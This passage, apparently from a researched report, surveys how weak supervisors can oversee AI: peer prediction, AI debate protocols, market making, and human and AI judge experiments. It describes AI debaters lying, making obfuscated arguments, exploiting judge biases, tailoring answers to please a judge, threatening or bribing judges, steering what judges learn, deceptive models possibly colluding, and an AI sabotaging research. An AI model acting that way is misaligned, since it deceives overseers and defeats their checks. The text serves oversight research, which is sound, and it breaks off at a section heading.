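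This market pays nothing for announcing the same number as everyone else, because that doesn't improve on the previous forecast. That is an advantage over the clown's payments. But the proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires traders to start with the same probabilities and to have evidence whose errors are independent. If they have all read the same misleading article, later traders repeat its error instead of correcting it. The last trader serves as the judge, so the error affects everyone's payment. Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't yet tested the design on people.

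An ordinary market that settles at its own closing price has fewer protections. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled that market at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected it to settle on the actual results, so its accuracy isn't evidence that self-settlement works.

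Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose adding a chat to a play-money market settled by a random draw. If the final price is 70 cents, Yes has a 70% chance of winning. They argue that exchanging probabilities alone can lose information. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely hypotheses is true. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a 50% chance. If the experts wrongly assume that they have the same evidence, they will see that they agree and stay at 50%, but if they tell each other what they know, they will be certain that the first is true. The proposal is theoretical, and its payments depend on what traders believe. Anyone holding Yes profits from any message that raises the price, so the design needs readers who can recognise bad arguments.

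### Settlement by vote

Polymarket's disputed contracts settle by a vote. If voters are rewarded for siding with the majority, they face the same problem as the two children. A voter who thinks Yes is right but expects No to win does better by voting No. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal to pay such voters by peer prediction, which would reward some minority votes but keep the empty equilibria.

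Voters may have little to coordinate on, as in the dispute over the Iran peace contract, which Dina reported was still unsettled on 15 June 2026. The dispute was about what "permanent" meant, and no later event was certain to resolve that. A voter could reason about what the contract's author meant or how the other voters would read it.

She might also own the contract she is voting on. A voter with 100,000 Yes tokens would receive $100,000 if Yes won and nothing if it lost, which could easily outweigh any reward for voting well. Large voters, such as the nine in the Iran dispute, are the most likely to change the result. Peer prediction offers little protection here because its proofs assume participants care only about the payments it makes.

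### Weak models as supervisors

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when a model answers questions that its supervisors can't. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, acts as the "expert". The expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, then reads a second model's answer and estimates again, without judging whether either is right. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If reading its answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, it scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps to predict what other models will say.

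In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used to compute those scores had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

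The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no measure.

| Parameters of the supervising model | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
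| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Very weak supervisors were therefore more useful as predictors than as judges, while stronger ones were more useful as judges. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert can't solve the question itself and relies heavily on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more, whereas a strong expert can already guess what the other models will say. The pattern was less clear when the task was to tell a 7-billion-parameter model's honest answers from its deceptive ones. An expert of equal size scored the honest answer higher on 74% of questions, and one with 360 million parameters did so on 79%.

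The method also worked much better in mathematics than in the humanities or general knowledge. Average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across areas of mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, which would weaken the assumption that peer prediction depends on.

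The training result is weaker evidence about exploitation than it may seem. Only one of the four models that wrote the training answers was told to deceive. The scores were also for answers written before training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn to produce more of the ones the expert scored highly.

Another problem is that deception earned higher scores than honesty when two or three of four models were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' proof covers only a model that deceives alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem. Models trained in the same way could plausibly give the same misleading answers without colluding, and those answers would predict one another well.

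## Why might debate favour the truth, and what does a biased judge change?

Peer prediction scores answers without anyone examining the reasons for them. In a debate, each AI system can tell the judge what is wrong with the other's answer. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so training should push both debaters towards honesty.

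"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

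The argument that debate favours the truth depends on the game being zero-sum. If the judge could reward both debaters for seeming honest, they might do better by telling consistent lies than by exposing each other's lies.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks one that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, after about 40 rounds. The judge only has to check some addition and whether that one number is prime, so Bob cannot win if Alice tells the truth from the start.

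Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system proposes answers for it to check, it can solve those in NP. If two AI systems debate perfectly in front of it, it can solve those in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

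The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, a judge can decide the debate by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits of it. For a circuit with a million gates, that is at most 23 bits.

In these theorems, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and it never makes a mistake in the final check. A human judge may well make one, and if the verdict depends on only a few bits, little else in the debate can offset the error.

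Irving and colleagues call their theoretical results analogies and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They infer from the theory that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capabilities would limit what debate can achieve, but they don't know whether people are above that threshold.

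### Which biases cancel out?

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows when a judge's biases matter. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that

log-odds of a correct verdict = evidence + the honest side's rhetorical advantage.

The first term measures how strongly the arguments favour the truth. The second is the honest side's gain from the judge's biases minus the dishonest side's gain, so it is negative if the dishonest side gains more.

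If the evidence is worth 1 in log-odds and neither side has a rhetorical advantage, the odds that the judge is right are about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If a confident tone is worth 2 and both debaters adopt it, the effects cancel and the judge is still right 73% of the time. An AI system arguing without an opponent would keep the whole benefit of the tone.

Now suppose the judge's biases give the dishonest side 1.5 more in log-odds than the honest side. The log-odds of a correct verdict fall to −0.5, and the judge is right only 38% of the time. The dishonest side wins the other 62% of debates, so training encourages lying. To get accuracy back above one half, the debate would have to bring out evidence worth more than 1.5.

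Better debaters won't necessarily make the judge more accurate, because skill magnifies whichever advantage is already larger. If debaters become twice as good at both presenting evidence and exploiting biases, accuracy falls from 38% to 27%. If the rhetorical deficit were only 0.5, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 62% to 73%.

A bias can also make the judge less accurate even if it favours neither side on average. Suppose the judge favours whoever speaks last by 1.5, and the honest side speaks last in half of the debates. The judge is right in 92% of those debates and 38% of the others, an average of 65%, compared with 73% without the bias. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time, and asking the judge who did better overall. This does not correct a bias that favours falsehood itself.

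Belief bias favours falsehood whenever the truth is surprising. When people already believe the truth, the bias helps the honest debater, but supervisors have less need of a debate then. A liar can also choose the falsehood that the judge will find most plausible, while an honest debater has to defend the truth.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that a liar gains from not having to commit to one lie, and that a debate's rules can favour some lies over others. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns to reveal six of its pixels to a judge, another program that couldn't see the rest. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when it didn't. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal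 only pixels with ink, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Some tricks for winning a debate have nothing to do with the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) leaves biased judges to later research, but warns that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge or try bribes and threats. A bribe or threat can work even if the debater couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believes otherwise. An honest debater could make the same threat, but only by bluffing.

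### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Even an unbiased judge may side with a liar who makes an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw the honest debater can't locate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with an example from number theory and note that obfuscation emerged without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

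Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. In the original game, Bob has to choose one claim to dispute and can only guess, so Alice wins if he picks any of the nine true ones.

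*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then only has to point to a wrong step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the problem is. A person training a model to write contracts, for example, would read the same number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. But Alice has to produce the full argument. A programmer in Alice's position would have to document why every piece of her code works, even the pieces nobody questions.

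This design can also cope with people who give different answers to the same question. At each step Alice states a probability, such as the chance that a judge would answer yes. If Bob disputes it, the verifier, a program that runs the checks, asks the judge the question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure. If every answer's probability shifts by a small amount, the probability of Alice's conclusion must shift by at most K times as much, where K is a fixed number. If K is 5, a bias of 2 percentage points on every question could move the conclusion's probability by at most 10 points.

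The protocol therefore tolerates random variation and small biases. It doesn't protect against a judge who is consistently wrong about a crucial step, because asking again produces the same mistake. It also needs a fixed but large number of judgments to settle each dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the formula for this number, which gives roughly 20 million or more when K is 1. In practice, a model that imitates the judge would have to make these judgments, and it might add its own biases.

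### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate lets the prover, Alice, keep her argument short without forcing the estimator, Bob, to find the flaw. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, which the debate turns to next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If she correctly names the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size, and if she gets the direction wrong, she loses points. Bob's estimates are checked against each other in the early rounds, and one is checked against a human judgment in the last round.

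In the large-number example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, so she will probably choose a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be only 10 points too low. If she divides that range into ten and does the same again, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains very little by confusing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can produce estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. The bound on his computation grows as 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the theory suits debates that divide claims into only a few parts.

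An honest prover has a harder task, because Bob can defeat a true argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and Alice claims that most did. Her conclusion fails only if a quarter of the favourable studies turn out to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must be right, has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat it. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes the protocol less useful on such questions, but it doesn't reward false answers. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an earlier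 version's definition of stability.

A stable argument might also survive a judge who makes scattered mistakes on subclaims. But the possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so when ρ is 4, the final human judgment counts four times as much as the round before it. This protects an honest Alice, who can recover in the last round everything she lost to Bob's earlier lies. If the judge is biased on the final question, the same weighting lets that one error outweigh all the sound reasoning before it.

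### What the proofs count as correct

The theory behind these protocols represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question. The correct answer to a large problem is then whatever a long calculation would produce if it consulted the oracle at each step that needs human judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same framework for a newer protocol. If the people whose judgment the oracle represents share a bias, a protocol can work exactly as proved and still produce the answer their bias implies.

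That the answer is true is a separate assumption, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate, with a model of human judges deciding the winner.

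The argument holds only if these judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. For Buhl and colleagues, this means that people's systematic errors must stay within some limit, and so must the model's errors in imitating people. They expect random errors to average out during training. They chose AI research partly because they expect people to be less biased about it than about moral or emotional subjects.

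They suggest testing human judges with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known. They admit that people who judge mathematics well may do badly on other subjects, that testers may overlook biases nobody has identified, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

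A low error rate offers little protection if debaters can choose what the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of questions, and a liar can steer a debate towards any of 200 unrelated ones. The judge has an 87% chance of being wrong on at least one of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that trained debaters may bring the judge an unusual selection of questions, mostly from the small share that people get wrong. Testing judges on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal this problem.

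The post suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Alice then wins only if her argument still works whichever answers Bob changes, so it would also work if those were the answers the judge got wrong. A reader objected that the questions relevant to the debate are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could use his whole allowance on them and defeat true claims too. One suggestion in reply was to raise the allowance until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would set the allowance near the largest that still permits useful work, which may be too small to cover the judge's errors.

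Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which discusses their work, they consider it crucial that a debate holds up in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary could steer it towards. Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. They also warn that a jury won't help if its members share the same bias.

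A debater may be able to exploit a judge even when the verdict is right. Holland and colleagues consider a debater who wins on the stated question while also trying to influence what the judge learns about something else. The debater can usually choose among many ways to win, for example by shifting each reported probability by less than the protocol would detect. The information this conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't guarantee an impartial account.

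### Paying a model to predict the judge

Debate is supposed to reward models for telling the truth, not for exploiting the judge. In AI market making, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, the task is to predict the judge. One model, the market, predicts the probability a human will assign to an answer after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, presents arguments to the human and earns points for changing the market's prediction. The market's score depends on how close its prediction is to the human's final belief.

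Suppose the market first predicts that the human will end up 70% confident that a bridge design is safe. The adversary points out a weak joint, and the prediction drops to 20%, which earns the adversary 50 points. After enough training, the market's first prediction already accounts for the objection and is near 20%. Once no argument can move the prediction much, the developer can use the first prediction as the answer.

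The case for trusting that prediction is that when the human is heading for a false belief, the adversary earns points by finding any argument that would correct it. A misleading argument shouldn't have a lasting effect, because a later argument can expose it, and the market's predictions will come to reflect this. The final belief should therefore be one that has survived every objection the adversary could find.

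But a belief can survive every objection and still be false. The human may find a falsehood persuasive and be unable to follow the refutation, or may distrust the kind of evidence that would refute it. It's also possible that no belief is stable. If the adversary can always change the human's mind, the market's predictions may never settle, even if they are right at some point.

The adversary can also profit from revealing information slowly, so its reward doesn't always favour the quickest route to the truth. Suppose a human wants to know how many of 100 coins landed heads, can look at only one coin at a time, and counts half a head for each coin she hasn't seen. If the adversary reveals the coins in random order, each one moves her estimate by half a head, so the adversary can earn points for every coin. But it would earn nothing if the market announced the right total at the start.

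The human's task is also harder in market making than in debate. A debate judge can rely on the opponent to dispute whichever part of an argument is wrong, so the judge needs to check only that part. In market making, the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown. In complexity theory, the basic version of market making corresponds to NP, while debate reaches PSPACE.

Hubinger's answer is to let the adversary cite the market's own predictions on simpler questions. To add up 100 numbers, the human could take the market's totals for the first 50 and the last 50 and add those two. This works if the market has already learned to add shorter lists correctly. Outside arithmetic, it is often unclear which question is simpler. Predictions can also support each other in a circle. For example, the adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, then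 defend that prediction by citing "8 − 5 = 2".

If a falsehood does survive, the market is rewarded for repeating it, because the reward depends on predicting what the human will believe, just as a forecaster might be paid according to a judge's verdict.

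## Do persuasive debaters mislead judges in experiments?

The theory leaves open how well real judges cope with persuasive lies. Researchers have studied this by having AI models debate in front of people or other models, without training the debaters to win. Liu and colleagues also gave one debater an unfair advantage. Their 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects, with a 50-cent bonus for a right answer. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent character. For this role, the researchers chose the innocent character whom readers of the story suspected most. Each debater described the case, made an argument and gave a rebuttal, with instructions not to invent facts.

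About four-fifths of the participants read a debate in which one side's argument and rebuttal targeted a known bias. That side might use technical jargon, write more, order its points so that first impressions counted for more, or rely on fallacies such as a false choice between two explanations. The culprit's accuser and the innocent person's accuser used these styles equally often, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

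Verdicts shifted towards the side with the bias-targeting style by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If a plain debate would have split the judges evenly, a debater using one of these styles could expect to win about 59% of the time, whether or not its accusation was true. The estimates for single biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, because only a fraction of the participants saw each style. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so the verbosity estimate does not isolate the effect of length.

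Six AI models judged every debate first. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise they rewrote it. The result therefore applies to manipulation that had already worked on an AI judge, not to average attempts. That may be a reasonable sample for thinking about training, because training also keeps whatever works.

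However, the opponent had no real chance to expose the trick, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches. The opponent's rebuttal still answered the plain version of the argument. A debater who had seen a false choice might have pointed it out, which could have helped the judges. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, and people who have just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased.

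The judges also found these cases hard. The debater who accused the real culprit won only about 52% of the debates, so being right raised a debater's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, less than half the effect of the style. That difference could be chance in a study of this size, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which exploiting a bias helps a debater most when the judge is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

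### Before and after a debate

Liu and colleagues compared manipulated debates with plain ones, so their study can't show whether people judge better after a debate than without one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by asking people the same question before and after they read a debate. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

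Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The answers divided people into two groups of similar size, one starting with a true belief and the other with a false one. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In this example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then defended one statement each for three rounds, and the participant answered again.

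Among the 92 people who did this, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for one statement, which was false half of the time, and participants could ask it questions. Among the 80 people in this condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after a debate.

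Some of this improvement could come from judges becoming unsure and guessing, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Guessing can't explain all of it, since those who began with a true general belief also improved, from 61.7% to 70.2%, although this change wasn't significant on its own. But the judges were still far from reliable after the debate. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, and people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

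In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The debaters could cite reference sources, and judges could question them between rounds. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after each kind of session.

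| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of these judges gave up their correct answer. When the consultant argued for the truth, about three-quarters of the judges who started with the wrong answer changed their minds. But judges had no second source to help them tell which kind of consultant they were talking to.

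Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges, but its advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so general scepticism about COVID-19 hardly predicted who would be wrong about these claims. The study is therefore a weaker test of strongly biased judges than readers might expect from its recruitment of sceptics.

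### When the judge is an AI model

Developers would probably use AI models to judge most debates in training, and the evidence on AI judges is less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested AI judges on the same debates. Some judges received no special instructions. Others received a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, telling them to hold either the true or the false general belief. For some smaller models, the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to strengthen the belief.

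The table shows accuracy before and after debate for five of the larger models. In the last column, half of the judges had a true belief and half a false one.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
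| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant, and all three were improvements. GPT-5.2 improved with no assigned belief, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with an assigned belief. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates, which is no better than guessing.

People and models may have differed because the models already knew most of the facts. A person could learn from a debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, but a model that started at 85% or 90% had little left to learn and could still be talked out of a right answer. The assigned beliefs also imitate human ones imperfectly. Judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may have been following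 the first instruction, so its answer is weak evidence of whether the arguments were convincing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when an AI judge benefits from debate. In its debates, one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The judge sees both the problem and the answer, so the debaters have no hidden information. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

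Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had itself checked the answer rather than summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
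|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two pairings, the critic was only about as good at this as the judge, so even a judge who trusted it completely would have gained nothing. Those judges also checked less once they had a critic's opinion to repeat. Because the two problems occurred together, it's unclear from five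 pairings which one matters more.

The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the more important error to fix for training, because it rewards the model for giving them.

Almost all of this gain came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the judges seem to have benefited more from a second opinion than from the back-and-forth meant to expose a liar. The critic's freedom to agree probably helped. When a critic has to object to every answer, an objection carries no information in itself, and the judge must decide from its content alone whether it is sound.

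### What hidden information contributed

Earlier experiments usually gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe mixed early results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In 2022, one- or two-turn debates between people didn't significantly help other people answer hard questions about a story. A 2023 study found that debates between skilled human debaters did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't.

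Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer out of two.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
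| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Nobody told either model which answer was correct. Debates between more persuasive models made the AI judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than its opponent did. When a single consultant argued with nobody to reply, the same kind of selection made the judge less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones.

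It also depended on a tool that checked whether quotations appeared in the story. Judges were told to trust only confirmed quotations. Without the tool, as Khan and colleagues point out, a liar could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge couldn't have found out. Like a rain gauge used to settle a weather contract, the tool established a few facts that the debaters couldn't dispute. When human judges still chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater had argued poorly, often by quoting the wrong passages.

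Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains extend to other tasks. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate also beat letting the judge answer unaided for all but the weakest judge, though every judge did even better when it read the article itself. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly, and it made a judge as capable as the debaters less accurate. Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving judges facts they lacked, which is easier than helping them weigh arguments about facts they already have.

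### Debaters who know their judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI debaters tailor their arguments to a judge's biases. They asked four models 145 moral and opinion questions on which each model gave consistent answers. Then they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and let the model choose which side to defend. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes.

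The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before arguing alone than before a debate, which suggests that an opponent might restrain some models. The two GPT models, however, switched more often before a debate.

This shows that models will try to please a judge, but it doesn't show that this works, because the model that judged was told to be objective and never played the character described. The questions also had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy. They found that models won more often when they defended their original view. If that holds more widely, it would give an honest debater some advantage over a liar, though it would also help a debater who sincerely believes something false. A separate model compared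 individual arguments and rated those against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though these won less often.

The judge's own opinion may have mattered more than either. When different pairs of models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side in about 78% to 86% of trials, depending on the format.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debaters' knowledge of the judge affects the judge's accuracy. They gave AI judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and told the debaters about the judge in only some of the sessions. Judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about them and 77.3% when they didn't. This knowledge made hardly any difference, perhaps because both debaters had it and the effects cancelled out. The debaters also had to defend the side they were given, so they could adapt their wording to the judge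 but couldn't switch to the answer the judge would like best.

Speaking order affects judges too, but not always in the same direction. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge strongly favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, human judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which suggests an advantage to speaking first. However, the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the two in which the honest debater went first may have been easier. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates in which the models took turns and those in which they spoke simultaneously.

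### How style can sway judges who still benefit

A judge can be open to manipulation and still be more accurate after a debate. Liu and colleagues measured how far a verdict moves when one side uses a trick, whereas the before-and-after studies measured how far it moves when a judge hears both sides.

Log-odds allow a rough comparison of the two effects. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a gain of about 0.66. The shift that Liu and colleagues found is about 0.35 for a judge who would otherwise be undecided. If only the liar used that style, accuracy after the debate would be about 49%, which is worse than 57.6% but still better than no debate. If only the honest side used it, accuracy would be about 66%. The studies used different tasks and people, so these figures illustrate the logic and don't predict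 the result of combining the two.

But better accuracy isn't enough for a developer who wants to use verdicts as rewards. In this example, the honest side wins 57.6% of the debates and the liar 42.4%, so defending the truth raises a debater's win rate by about 15 points, while the style raises it by about 8 or 9. A debater can do both. If a style helps both sides equally, its effects cancel out, so the danger is a style that helps liars more. Fallacies are an obvious candidate, because a debater with good evidence has less need of them. Liu and colleagues report a single average for both sides, so their results don't show whether any of their styles helps liars more.

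Judges may also be able to protect themselves by focusing on physical evidence. Among the participants in that study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who reason well may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so it is unclear whether telling judges to do so would help.

### What assigned positions leave untested

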